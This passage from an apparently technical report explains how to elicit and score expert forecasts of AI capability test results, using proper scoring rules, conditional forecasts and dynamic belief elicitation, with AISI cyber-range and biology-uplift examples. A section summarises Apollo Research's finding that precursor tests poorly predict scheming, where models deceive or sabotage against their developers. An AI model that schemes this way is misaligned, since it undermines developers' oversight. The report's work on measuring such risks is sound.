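The problem also occurs under the ordinary quadratic rule and with beliefs that participants form themselves. In an online test of that rule, for probabilities other than 0.5, 39.2% of reports were false when participants had full information and 25.6% when they did not. The researchers also repeated a well-known study of confidence, in which participants estimate their chance of coming first in an arithmetic contest. Among those who did not see the payoffs, men put their chances 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. The gap was 4 points, and not statistically significant, among those who saw the payoffs. A similar pull towards 0.5 could hide a real disagreement between two groups of experts about a model.

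### Unpaid questions as a rival

If incentives can make reports worse, organisers might do as well without them. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared unpaid questions with two paid methods, again using probabilities that the experimenters supplied. The paid methods were the binarized rule and a version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. In the latter, the participant states a probability and the computer then draws a random percentage. If the draw is higher than the stated probability, the participant gets a lottery ticket with that chance of winning. If it is lower, the participant wins if the event happens. An honest report always gives the participant the better of the two chances.

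Both paid methods took participants more time and effort. The binarized rule produced systematically larger errors than the unpaid questions, and the lottery-ticket method also reduced accuracy, though by less. Specialists are presumably better with numbers than most online participants, but this may not help them under the binarized rule. According to a research-blog summary of the study, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, people with strong numerical skills made fewer errors with the lottery tickets but did no better than others under the binarized rule.

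An earlier comparison, Burdea and Woon's *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021), was more favorable to incentive payments. It found no difference in average accuracy between a flat fee and the two incentivized methods, but incentives did help less-educated participants.

These results count against the claim that a strictly proper payment will by itself produce honest forecasts. They are weaker evidence on whether payment can overcome a reason to lie, such as a risk to one's career, because the participants had no such reason. The participants also needed no research to repeat a number from a screen, so the experiments cannot show whether money would persuade a specialist to spend a week reading task descriptions.

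### Paying for a week of study

An expert's financial reward for studying is the amount by which it raises their expected payment. Suppose a week of study would move the forecast of the expert in the example from 0.30 to either 0.60, with probability 0.4, or 0.10, with probability 0.6. Their expected payment under the quadratic rule would rise from $395 to $425. Honest reporting maximizes their expected payment whether or not they study, but the week of study adds only $30.

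In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) looked for the rule that makes studying raise an expert's expected payment the most when the organisers cannot pay more than a fixed maximum. Under the best rule for a single yes-or-no question, a graph of the expert's expected payment against their belief is V-shaped, with its lowest point at the belief they start with. In the example, the organisers would ask the expert whether the model will reach the threshold, and pay $500 for a correct "yes", $214 for a correct "no" and nothing for a wrong answer. Without studying, the expert expects $150 from either answer. After studying, they expect $300 if their belief has risen to 0.60 and $193 if it has fallen to 0.10. This averages $236, so the week of study is now worth $86 to them.

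The unequal prizes matter because if both correct answers paid $500, an expert who had done no work could say "no" and expect $350. Studying would raise that by only $40.

With the V-shaped rule, however, the organisers learn only which side of 0.30 the expert's probability is on. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule makes honest reporting strictly best again. With four parts V-shaped rule to one part quadratic, the week would be worth about $75, but the penalty for a misreport on the correct side of 0.30 would be only a fifth of the already small penalty under the quadratic rule alone.

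Organisers also need to know the expert's starting forecast. If an expert starts at 0.10 and another day of reading could only move them to 0.05 or 0.15, they gain nothing from that day under a V with its point at 0.30. The quadratic rule offers at least $1.25 for it. In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, Chen and Yu (2021) studied experts who can keep refining a forecast in small steps, when organisers don't know exactly what the experts might learn. They limited the expected payment instead of the largest possible one, which allowed them to include the logarithmic rule. They found that the quadratic rule is the best smooth rule under general conditions on how the steps shrink. The logarithmic rule is best when the expert is estimating an unknown success rate from repeated trials, as someone might by running similar tasks on an older model.

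With many questions, the usual practice of averaging scores can almost remove the reward for effort. Suppose an expert must predict success or failure on each of the 40 tasks and initially gives each a 0.50 chance of success. Studying has a 1-in-40 chance of revealing the answer to each task. If the organisers average 40 separate bets with a total maximum of $500, studying adds $6.25 to the expected payment. If they let the expert choose one task after studying and stake the whole $500 on it, studying adds about $159, because the expert has a 64% chance of having found at least one answer. Li and colleagues prove that giving experts this choice always achieves at least one-eighth of the best possible incentive. However, the expert then has no financial reason to be careful about the other 39 answers, which the organisers presumably also want.

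### One final report or several

Research often continues until the expert finds something or gives up. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) models this as a search for a "red flag", as when an analyst combs through a company's accounts before an investor buys it. In each period the expert either makes an effort to search or does nothing. A search may turn up one piece of evidence, after which there is nothing more to learn. Finding nothing may also shift the expert's belief. The organisers want the expert to keep searching for as long as possible, but they see only what the expert reports and, eventually, what happened.

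The best rule for motivating effort is hard to apply because it must be centered on the expert's current belief, which changes during the search. Raising the rewards over time does not solve this problem, because the expert could stop working, wait for the better terms and then pretend to have found something. The strongest scheme instead lowers some rewards over time. It requires reports along the way, because an expert who reported only at the end could claim an early discovery to get the more generous terms.

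Li and Libgober prove that a single report at the end, with a suitable scoring rule, elicits as much effort as any such scheme in three cases:

- Finding nothing is uninformative, so the expert's belief stays the same until they find evidence.
- Any evidence they find settles the question completely.
- Only one kind of evidence exists, so a discovery always moves the belief in the same direction, even if it does not settle the question.

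Asking for reports during the search can help when evidence might point in either direction without being conclusive and finding nothing also shifts the expert's belief. In one numerical example, the expert starts with a belief of 2/3 and can search for ten periods. Encouraging evidence raises the belief to 0.87 if it arrives in the first period, discouraging evidence lowers it to 0.50, and ten empty searches lower it to 0.19. If each search costs the expert between 4.1% and 4.9% of the maximum reward, changing the payment terms over time can keep them searching to the end, but a single final report cannot. With a maximum of $500, that is between about $20 and $25 per search. This range is narrow, and the advantage disappears when there are only two periods.

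A single forecast is enough when an expert searches records of earlier tests for one particular breakthrough, such as the model completing the hardest stage of an attack, because the expert is looking for only one kind of evidence. An expert who reads the same records for any signs of strength or weakness could find inconclusive evidence of either, and might work longer if they had to report each week. But the payment terms for weekly reports would be much harder to explain than the binarized rule, which participants already handled badly, so one final report is the better starting point.

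### Briefing and paying specialists

Organisers should tell experts that honest reports maximise their expected score, describe the payment rule in words, and keep payoff tables off the screen where experts enter their forecasts. They should still give the exact formula to anyone who asks. Hiding it would be hard to defend to specialists, and Danz and colleagues are uneasy about a payment rule that participants cannot inspect. In their experiment, only one of the 60 participants who received no details asked for them. A short practice round with known probabilities would show which experts are distorting their reports.

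Forecast bonuses are an expensive way to buy a specialist's time. If a week of work costs $4,000, the V-shaped rule in the example would need a top prize of about $23,000 per expert to cover that cost, and the quadratic rule would need about $67,000. A cheaper approach is to pay a fee for the week on condition that the expert produces visible work, such as notes on how the model might fail at each task. A modest bonus can then reward accuracy.

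When a decision depends on a single cutoff, Danz and colleagues suggest asking experts only whether their probability is above or below it. A developer that would tighten security at a probability of 0.10 could offer each expert a choice between a prize if the model reaches the capability threshold and a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of the same prize. An expert who believes the probability is 0.30 would cut their chance of winning from 30% to 10% by choosing the ticket. Under the binarized rule, reporting 0.10 instead of 0.30 would cut their chance only from 79% to 75%.

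## Forecasting observations that the evaluators will record

Two experts who both give a model a 0.30 chance of reaching the threshold will receive the same score for that forecast, even if one expects the model to start well and fail later while the other doubts that it will make any progress. Organisers can learn more by also asking experts to forecast intermediate observations that anyone can check afterwards, such as the stages the model completes, the time or tokens (pieces of text that a model reads and writes) it uses, the types of error it makes, and its results on easier tests.

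Evaluators already record many results that an expert could forecast before the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI also plots the number of steps completed against the tokens used. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that this chart marks nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network.

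### Splitting a forecast into two parts

Suppose that the 40-task test begins with the easier tasks, and that the organisers define a milestone: the model solves at least five of the first ten. They ask the expert for three probabilities:

- 0.5 that the model reaches the milestone
- 0.5 that it goes on to reach the threshold if it reaches the milestone
- 0.1 that it reaches the threshold if it misses the milestone

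The last two are conditional forecasts, which apply only if the stated condition holds. Together the three numbers imply that the expert's overall forecast is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. They also give a joint forecast, which is a probability for every combination of observation and result. For example, the probability that the model reaches both the milestone and the threshold is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

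Under the logarithmic rule, organisers can score the milestone first and the conditional forecast afterwards. The two scores add up to the score for the joint forecast, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

| What happens | Joint probability | Score for the milestone | Score for the conditional forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone reached, threshold reached | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −1.39 |
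| Milestone reached, threshold missed | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −1.39 |
| Milestone missed, threshold reached | 0.05 | −0.69 | −2.30 | −3.00 |
| Milestone missed, threshold missed | 0.45 | −0.69 | −0.11 | −0.80 |

The organisers score only the conditional forecast whose condition came true. Honesty is still the best strategy, because the expert does not know in advance which forecast they will score. But an expert who gives a milestone a probability of 0.02 has little reason to think hard about what would follow it, since the organisers will probably never score that forecast.

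*Entropy-Regularized Inference* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2025) calls this additive property "aggregation coherence". A forecaster who predicts a continent and then a country within it should earn the same total as one who predicts the country directly. The quadratic rule lacks this property. If the model reaches both the milestone and the threshold, the expert in the example scores −0.83 for the joint forecast but a total of −1.00 when it is scored in two stages. The choice of method can even change which of two experts scores higher.

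Organisers can still use the quadratic rule in stages. As Dawid and Musio explain in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014), a sum of strictly proper scores is strictly proper if the separate forecasts together determine the joint forecast. The three numbers in the example meet this condition. Organisers can therefore also give the conditional forecast more weight than the milestone forecast, as long as they fix the weights beforehand.

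The number of questions can grow quickly. With three yes-or-no observations, an expert would need 7 probabilities to describe every combination, and another 8 to forecast the final result after each combination. A chain of stages requires far fewer, because a model that fails one stage never reaches the next. For AISI's nine milestones, an expert could give nine numbers, one for the chance of reaching each milestone given that the model has reached the one before. The organisers would sum the logarithmic scores up to and including the first milestone the model misses.

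### Errors that the overall forecast hides

Suppose a second expert gives the milestone a probability of only 0.25, but thinks the model has a 0.9 probability of reaching the threshold if it reaches the milestone and a 0.1 probability if it does not. This expert's overall forecast is also 0.30, because 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

If the model reaches the milestone but misses the threshold, both experts score −0.36 for the overall result, which looks respectable. For the joint forecast, the first scores −1.39 and the second −3.69. The second expert loses 1.39 for doubting that the model would reach the milestone and 2.30 for being too sure that it would then reach the threshold. These errors cancelled out in the overall forecast. If the first expert's beliefs are correct, that expert will score an average of 0.40 more per test on the joint forecast, but the two will score the same on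 the overall result however many tests are run.

The error matters to a developer that wants to act early. If it followed the second expert's advice, it would treat a good start as near proof of a dangerous ability, even though the first expert expects half of such models to fall short. One test cannot settle who is right, because a well-judged conditional forecast can score badly by chance. Organisers need several tests, or a milestone within each of many tasks.

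An overall result can hide a forecaster's mistaken reasoning, as AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", shows. It represents an attack on industrial equipment, and the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete it. An expert who had predicted failure because the model would struggle with industrial systems would have scored well. But the model got stuck in the parts that involve ordinary computer systems, so the test had hardly tested its ability with industrial ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. Asking experts where the model would stop could have exposed the mistake at the first test.

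### Choosing what to ask about

An observation is worth asking about if it is likely to change the expert's forecast of the result. The logarithmic score can measure this. In the original example, the expert's expected score for the result is −0.611 before learning whether the model reached the milestone and −0.509 on average afterward. The difference, 0.102, is the mutual information between the milestone and the result.

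Observations that would change a forecast a lot are often less useful than they seem, because they are unlikely. Suppose that a different milestone has a probability of only 0.02 but would raise the chance of reaching the threshold to 0.95. Missing it would lower the expert's forecast only from 0.30 to 0.287, so its mutual information with the result is just 0.020. A milestone that the model is certain to reach has zero mutual information with the result.

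In *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute used a related measure to find questions relevant to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Researchers interviewed 21 AI and existential-risk experts and three highly skilled forecasters, and turned their answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

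These figures measure how much the forecasters expected to change their minds, but the forecasters may not change them when the events occur. The interviews also took a lot of work. The institute suggests writing only one or two questions per interview in future. This would also suit an evaluation with a limited budget, because each additional question leaves less money to reward forecasts on the others.

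Intermediate observations are especially useful when hardly anyone is likely to complete the whole task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial that gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with AI models and 5 of the 76 without them completed the core sequence needed to produce a virus. With so few successes, it is hard to tell from the main result which forecasters understood the models' effect. Growing cells was easier, and among participants who stayed for the full study, 79.7% of those with AI models and 62.5% of the others succeeded.

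### When an early sign is a poor predictor

The assumption that precursor abilities will appear before dangerous ones amounts to a conditional forecast that a model is very unlikely to have the dangerous ability if it fails a test of the precursor.

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) checked whether tests of precursor abilities predict scheming, in which a model uses deception or sabotage to pursue goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. In May 2024, Apollo wrote tests of whether models could reason about themselves and about what other people know, abilities it expected to precede scheming. It began testing for scheming directly that December. It later ran both sets of tests on 22 models, 100 times per test, with easy, medium and hard versions.

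The easy precursor tests were somewhat useful predictors of scheming scores, but the hard ones were uninformative or misleading. Apollo tried many pairs of cutoffs, looking for a precursor score below which no model would exceed a given scheming score. It found pairs with few misses, but the rules they defined were often almost trivially true. Precursor scores also explained little of the variation in scheming scores.

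The hard precursor tests often depended on one unexpected insight. In one, the model has to write an email containing a particular word, but a filter scrambles the word. The easy version includes a description of the filter and the location of the list of forbidden words. The hard version includes no hint, and even very capable models often scored zero because they did not check whether something was altering their output. Such a test cannot give much warning, because nearly every model fails it.

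Apollo considers the precursor tests clearly too unreliable for high-stakes decisions and recommends testing the dangerous ability directly where possible. The study was small and less rigorous than a full paper. The scheming tests also partly measure whether a model is willing to scheme, which a test of ability could not predict. Still, the comparison gave the precursor tests an advantage, because Apollo could look for patterns after seeing both sets of results.

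Early signs can help predict a capability when researchers understand the mechanism behind it. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a way to predict when a language model in training will develop induction heads, circuits that help it continue patterns from earlier in a text, by checking for a precursor of the circuit inside the model. The method raised no false alarms in 18 training runs in which the researchers had blocked the ability from developing, and it passed a preregistered blind test. But an induction head is far simpler than the ability to plan an attack on a network.

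Before relying on an easier test, organisers can check how well its results have predicted results on harder ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should extend a proxy task's results to less similar tasks only if, on new data, the proxy explains more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks. This modest standard is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5. Organisers should also ask experts for the probability that a model which fails the easier test will pass the harder one. If several such models then pass, the logarithmic score will penalise experts who gave this a probability near zero.

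### Questions with answers that anyone can check

Before the test, organisers should set rules that specify the token limit and the model version, because both can change the answer. AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its shorter hacking tasks. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and once AISI removed the limit, it solved the sixth every time too. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the earlier version.

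For studies with human participants, the question writer also has to specify whose results count. If the question had been whether the AI group in the biology trial would do significantly better at growing cells, the answer at the usual 0.05 cutoff would have been no for all participants (p = 0.059) but yes for those who stayed to the end (p = 0.025).

Evaluators can establish where a model stopped more easily than why it stopped. On "The Last Ones", the open model GLM-5.2 progressed about as quickly as Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* cautions that the step counts do not show whether such stalls come from weak hacking skills or difficulty sustaining a long plan. If organisers want experts to forecast error types, they can define a few categories with examples and have two reviewers who have not seen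 the forecasts classify each failed attempt from the log. Observations that only the expert can interpret need a different method.

### Revising forecasts while the test runs

Conditional forecasts already state how an expert would respond to a listed observation. In the original example, the forecast should rise to 0.5 if the model reaches the milestone and fall to 0.1 if it does not. Experts may also want to respond to observations that weren't listed, so organisers can let them submit revisions during the test. Organisers should still score the locked forecast separately from any revisions.

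The usual way to score a forecast that changes is to average its scores over time. Metaculus gives the example of a question that stays open for five days and resolves as "yes". A forecaster submits nothing on the first day, then says 40% on the second, 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth. On the platform's scale, where a forecast of 50% earns 0, the daily scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, which average 27. The fourth day's score is the same as the third's because a forecast stands until the forecaster changes it.

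Each day is effectively a separate question with the same answer. Honest reporting gives the forecaster the best expected score on each day, and therefore the best expected average. The days can have different weights. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) describes a scheme that multiplies a proper score by a factor that shrinks over time, to reward early reports. But the organisers must fix the weights in advance, because weights that depend on the result give experts a reason to misreport.

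This can happen by accident when a test might end early. Suppose that the evaluators start all 40 tasks at once and allow ten days. The answer is "yes" as soon as the model solves its 20th task, but it cannot be "no" until the ten days are over. The expert, who believes 0.30, thinks that the model will reach 20 at the end of the second day or not at all. If the organisers average only the days until they know the answer, the first two days make up the whole average after a "yes" but only a fifth of it after a "no". With x as the expert's report on those two days, the part of the expected logarithmic score that depends on x is

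0.30 ln x + 0.70 × 0.2 × ln(1 − x).

This is highest when x = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.14), or about 0.68. The expert does best by reporting more than double their true probability, then lowering the forecast to 0 on the third day if the model has not reached the threshold.

Averaging over all ten scheduled days, even if the answer is known early, fixes this. Each day after the answer is known gets a score of 0, so the first two days count for a fifth of the average in either case, and the best report is again 0.30. Metaculus calls this method "score truncation".

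Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that the scoring rule of Good Judgment Open, a large forecasting site, had this flaw. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and otherwise the question closes with a "no" after a year. A forecaster gets the best expected score by first reporting 74% instead of 10%. Good Judgment told them it already knew about the problem and had raised it during an earlier US government forecasting programme, but other participants voted against correcting the rule. Sempere and Lawsen recommend the same remedy as Metaculus but, confusingly, describe it as *not* truncating the participation rate. *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark that replays world events to AI agents, averages scores over the days until a question resolves, which is safe only if the resolution date does not depend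 on the answer.

Truncation reduces forecasters' goodwill. If the model reaches the threshold on the second day, an expert who confidently predicted this gets only two days of good scores. Metaculus users often ask why they scored so little for being right. Organisers should explain the rule before the test starts.

Even a correctly averaged score can distort forecasts if organisers pay it as soon as the event happens. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that people who prefer earlier rewards then have a reason to exaggerate the chance of an early "yes", because only a "yes" can bring an early reward. In their data, 202 Metaculus users gave an average forecast of 32.9% to events with a fixed date and 36.4% to events that could happen early, although both kinds happened 30% of the time.

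An unrelated bias about sudden events could produce a similar gap. However, in a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen, forecasts were too low, as we would expect if early rewards caused the gap. Most of the questions lasted for months, so the effect should be smaller in a ten-day test. Organisers can avoid the effect by publishing all scores and paying all experts on a single date fixed before the test begins, even if the model reaches the threshold on the first day.

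## Eliciting what an expert expects to learn along the way

Organisers can reward forecasts of a milestone because the evaluators record whether the model reached it. For some observations, such as a transcript (the log of what a model wrote and did during a task), the evaluators can record that an expert read it but not what the expert learned from it. One expert may take a transcript as a sign that the model was close to success, and another may take the same transcript as a sign that it was guessing.

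Organisers may still want to know beforehand how much an expert expects reading the transcripts to change their forecast. Suppose two experts both give a model a 0.5 chance of reaching the threshold. One expects the transcripts to settle the matter and move their forecast to either 0 or 1. The other expects to learn nothing and stay at 0.5. Their forecasts are the same, but they have different second-order beliefs, meaning their probabilities for what their own later beliefs will be.

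### Deciding now or waiting

Chambers and Lambert (2014), in *Dynamically Eliciting Unobservable Information*, explain why this matters with an example. Alice is planning a ski trip for Saturday and can book a hotel for $200 today or $250 later in the week. The trip is worth $500 to her if there is snow and nothing otherwise. Bob, a weather specialist, puts the chance of snow at 0.5, so booking today is worth $50 on average.

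If Bob expects to learn nothing more during the week, Alice should book today. If he instead expects Wednesday's measurements to move his forecast to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability, she does better to wait and book only if the forecast rises. It rises half the time, and booking then gains her $150 on average, so waiting is worth $75.

A developer choosing between tightening security now and waiting for a review of the transcripts is in Alice's position. In their *Supplement to "Dynamic Belief Elicitation"* (2021), Chambers and Lambert prove that the expert's current forecast is enough only for a narrow class of two-stage decisions, where the first choice neither limits the options in the second nor changes their value. They also prove that someone who knows an expert's second-order beliefs, and hears how the expert's belief then changes, can decide as well as if they had delegated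 the whole decision to the expert.

Organisers who only want to find good forecasters may not need to ask them what they expect to learn. The supplement describes an employer choosing among forecasters who privately know how accurate their information will be. If the employer gains on average from hiring those who predict correctly and loses from hiring those who do not, it does best by asking which result is more likely and hiring anyone who gets it right, and asking about accuracy as well does not improve the outcome.

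### Why scoring both forecasts is not enough

Scoring one forecast before the reading and another after it doesn't elicit how much an expert expects to learn. Under a strictly proper rule, both experts in the example honestly report 0.5 the first time. This is the average of the later beliefs each expert thinks possible, and it doesn't show how spread out those beliefs are. The second forecast shows how far an expert moved, but it comes after Alice has had to decide about the hotel, and it doesn't show how far the expert expected to move. Someone who moves to 0.8 may have thought beforehand that 0.6 was the most they could reach.

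Organisers might therefore ask experts to predict how far their forecast will move, and score the prediction against the later forecast. This gives experts a reason to make the prediction come true. Suppose that an expert who starts at 0.5 predicts a movement of 0.1, but the transcripts then raise their belief to 0.7. The organisers score the later forecast with the quadratic rule and subtract the squared error of the predicted movement. If the expert reports q, they expect to lose

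2(q − 0.7)² + (q − 0.6)²

compared with a perfect prediction and an honest forecast. This is smallest when q is about 0.667, so the expert does best by understating how much they learned. Making the later forecast count ten times as much brings the best report closer to the truth, at 0.695, but not all the way.

Chambers and Lambert (2018), in *Dynamic Belief Elicitation*, prove that an expert will sometimes gain by lying under any scheme in which one payment compares the first report with the second and another compares the second report with the result. The loss from a small lie in the second report grows with the square of the lie, while the gain from matching the first report usually grows in direct proportion to it, so the gain is larger when the lie is small enough. The problem disappears when experts predict someone else's later forecast, because they cannot change it.

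### Six dollars now or a choice later

Chambers and Lambert's solution is to find out what the expert would choose if the organisers offered them various deals. Their example concerns a student about to take a pass-fail test, but it works equally well for a model. Before the expert reads the transcripts, the organisers offer a choice between two deals:

- $6 for certain
- the right to choose, after reading the transcripts, between a bet that pays $10 if the model reaches the threshold and a bet that pays $10 if it does not

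An expert who starts at 0.5 and expects to learn nothing values either bet at $5, so they take the $6. An expert who also starts at 0.5 but expects to learn everything values the later choice at $10, because they expect to know which bet to pick, so they turn down the $6.

One choice shows only whether the right to choose later is worth more than $6. The organisers could find its exact value by varying the certain sum, but that value would not fully describe the expert's second-order belief, because different beliefs can give the same value. Suppose one expert expects their probability to move to 0.7 or 0.3, with equal chance, and another thinks there is a 0.4 chance of learning the answer and a 0.6 chance of learning nothing. The right to choose later is worth $7 to both.

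A different pair of options separates the two experts. Suppose that after the reading they can choose between $8 for certain and $10 if the model reaches the threshold. The expert whose forecast will never go above 0.7 will always take the $8. The other has a 0.2 chance of learning that the model will reach the threshold and collecting $10, and will otherwise take the $8, so the choice is worth $8.40 to them on average. Chambers and Lambert show that for any two experts whose second-order beliefs differ, some pair of options will separate them.

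### Drawing the deal at random

No expert would respond to an endless series of offers, so the organisers can instead ask for the second-order belief itself, draw one deal at random and choose on the expert's behalf. For a single yes-or-no result and one round of reading, the protocol has four steps.

1. Before reading, the expert lists the probabilities they might hold afterwards and the chance of ending up at each.
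2. The organisers draw two sums, A and B, independently and at random between $0 and $10.
3. From the expert's list, they calculate the value of a later choice between B for certain and a bet that pays $10 if the model reaches the threshold.
4. If A is at least as large as this value, they pay A and stop. Otherwise the expert reads the transcripts and then chooses between B and the bet.

The organisers use the list only to pick whichever deal is worth more to the expert, so they can pick the worse one only if the list is false. For example, if the later choice is worth $7 to the expert but the list implies $5, and A turns out to be $6, the organisers will pay $6 when the expert would have preferred the choice. The expert submits the list before learning A and B, so they cannot tell which lies would be harmless.

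To show that honesty is the *only* best strategy, let the largest payment be 1 and let P be the expert's uncertain later belief. The later choice is worth V(B), the average of whichever is larger, B or P. If the reported list implies a value W(B) instead, the organisers make the wrong decision whenever A falls between V(B) and W(B). Averaged over all possible draws of A, this costs the expert ½(W(B) − V(B))². Averaging over B as well gives the total expected loss:

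½ ∫ (W(B) − V(B))² dB, with B running from 0 to 1.

The loss is zero only if the list implies the right value for every B, and only the true second-order belief does this. If the organisers raise B by a cent, the value of the later choice rises by a cent times the chance that the expert will take B, which is the chance that their later belief will be below B. The values for all B therefore determine the chance that the later belief will be below any given probability, and together these chances make up the second-order belief.

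The organisers can learn the later belief in the same way. They ask for a new probability after the reading, and only then draw A and B. If the later choice applies, they pick the bet for the expert when the new probability is above B and the certain sum when it is below. Unlike the scheme that scored predicted movements, this protocol never rewards an expert for making the second report agree with the first.

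### The general theorem

Chambers and Lambert extend the idea to any fixed number of rounds in which the expert may learn something. This requires a richer set of deals, built from menus. A menu is a set of bets from which the expert must eventually take one. With one round of reading, the organisers choose a menu on the expert's behalf before the reading and a bet from that menu afterwards. With two rounds, they start from a set of sets of menus, and each further round adds another level of nesting.

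The theorem concerns organisers who draw the starting menu at random, in such a way that every finite menu, or one as close to it as anyone likes, has some chance of coming up. Reporting honestly in every round is then the expert's only best strategy, including after an earlier false report. The result can be one of a finite list or a number in a bounded range. The theorem also makes several assumptions:

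- The expert wants the highest expected payment and does not mind when it arrives.
- They have probabilities for their own later beliefs and update by Bayes' rule.
- The organisers know all the possible results, and the true one eventually becomes public.
- The organisers keep the draws secret until the expert has made the last report.

Organisers can relax the assumption about risk by paying in chances of a fixed prize, as the binarized scoring rule does.

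With two rounds of reading, the expert also has a third-order belief, which gives probabilities for what their second-order belief will be after the first round. The extra menus are necessary because the obvious extension of the four-step protocol only draws three random sums instead of two. Chambers and Lambert found simple third-order beliefs that this extension cannot tell apart. A similar problem arises with only one round of reading if organisers want forecasts for all four ranges of the 40-task test. Running the four-step protocol once per range would show how much each probability might move, but not which ones would move together. The version for several results uses bets that pay out on a random mixture of the ranges, and the supplement gives a short algorithm for calculating the payments.

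A second theorem shows that these protocols can match the payments of any other protocol with the same guarantee as closely as anyone likes, as long as the other protocol's payments vary continuously with the reports. Organisers who want stronger incentives therefore have little reason to look for a different type of protocol, but they can change how often each deal comes up.

### One transcript review before the 40-task test

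This example applies the four-step protocol to the 40-task test, using invented figures. The evaluators run the model on a practice task that is not one of the 40, and the expert will read the transcript before the test begins. The expert currently gives the model a 0.30 chance of reaching the threshold. They report a 0.25 chance that the transcript will raise that estimate to 0.90 and a 0.75 chance that it will lower it to 0.10. The numbers are consistent because 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.30.

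The largest payment is $500. Suppose the organisers draw $230 for A and $200 for B. If the transcript raises the expert's belief to 0.90, the bet will be worth $450. If it lowers their belief to 0.10, they will take the $200. The later choice is therefore worth 0.25 × $450 + 0.75 × $200 = $262.50, which is more than $230, so the organisers give the expert that choice. If the expert had claimed they would learn nothing, the organisers would have valued the choice at $200 and paid the $230, leaving the expert $32.50 worse off on average.

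The report could change what the developer should do. Suppose the developer can tighten security now for $200,000 or after the review for $250,000, and that reaching the threshold unprepared would cost it $1 million in delays. If the expert will learn nothing, the developer should act now. If the expert's report is right, the developer should wait and act only if the forecast rises to 0.90, which gives an expected cost of 0.25 × $250,000 + 0.75 × 0.10 × $1,000,000 = $137,500. That is $62,500 less than acting now, so the review is worth up to that much to the developer, even though the current forecast is 0.30 in both cases.

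### How little a false report costs

The expert in the illustration expects about $353 from honest reports. False reports before the reading would cost them very little.

| What the expert reports before reading | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0.90 with probability 0.25, otherwise 0.10 (the truth) | $0 |
| 0.70 with probability 1/3, otherwise 0.10 | $0.17 |
| 1 with probability 0.30, otherwise 0 | $0.58 |
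| 0.30 whatever the transcript contains | $1.50 |

An expert who conceals everything they expect to learn gives up $1.50, while the developer makes a mistake that costs it $62,500. The expert's penalty is small because most random draws lead to the same decision whether or not the expert conceals this information. Chambers and Lambert prove that the expected loss is at most 0.5% of the largest payment, or $2.50 here, if the expert's reported chance of ending up at or below any given probability is always within 0.1 of the truth. They present this as reassurance for experts who can only describe their beliefs roughly, but it also means that an expert with a reason to distort the report can do so and lose very little money.

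More rounds make the task harder. An expert might describe dozens of possible observations and how each would affect the next, but the organisers would still have only one public result, perhaps a single yes or no, to score the whole report against. The theorem guarantees that honesty is strictly best in such cases, but does not establish by how much.

Organisers can create a stronger incentive by asking the expert for less information. An expert who expects to learn more also expects a higher payment for their later forecast. Under the quadratic payment of up to $500, the expert in the illustration expects $395 if they learn nothing and $455 if they learn as much as they expect to. Before the reading, the organisers can ask for the smallest certain sum the expert would accept in place of the payment for the later forecast. Once the result is known, the organisers draw a sum between $300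 and $500. If the drawn sum is at least as large as the expert's answer, they pay the drawn sum. Otherwise, they pay for the later forecast.

An expert who pretends that they will learn nothing, and so answers $395 instead of $455, now loses $9 on average instead of $1.50. The incentive to report the later forecast honestly is also stronger. An expert who gives an honest first answer but later reports 0.30 when they believe 0.10 loses $15.50, compared with $4 under the four-step protocol. But the organisers learn only one number, which summarises how uncertain the expert expects to be after the reading.

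Chambers and Lambert use a version of this method for experts who expect to learn either everything or nothing. *Nondistortionary elicitation of beliefs in dynamic problems* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) shows that organisers can reward honest answers to a wide range of single questions about expected learning if the expert's own choices do not affect what they learn. When those choices do affect it, organisers can ask far fewer questions without the reward distorting the expert's behaviour. In one example, a doctor chooses between a blood test and a biopsy before deciding on treatment. Any reward for correctly answering "How likely are you to prescribe chemotherapy?" could change which test the doctor picks. Organisers should therefore decide in advance which transcripts the reviewers will read, and avoid putting such questions to the people who choose the next test.

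### Experts who misjudge their own learning

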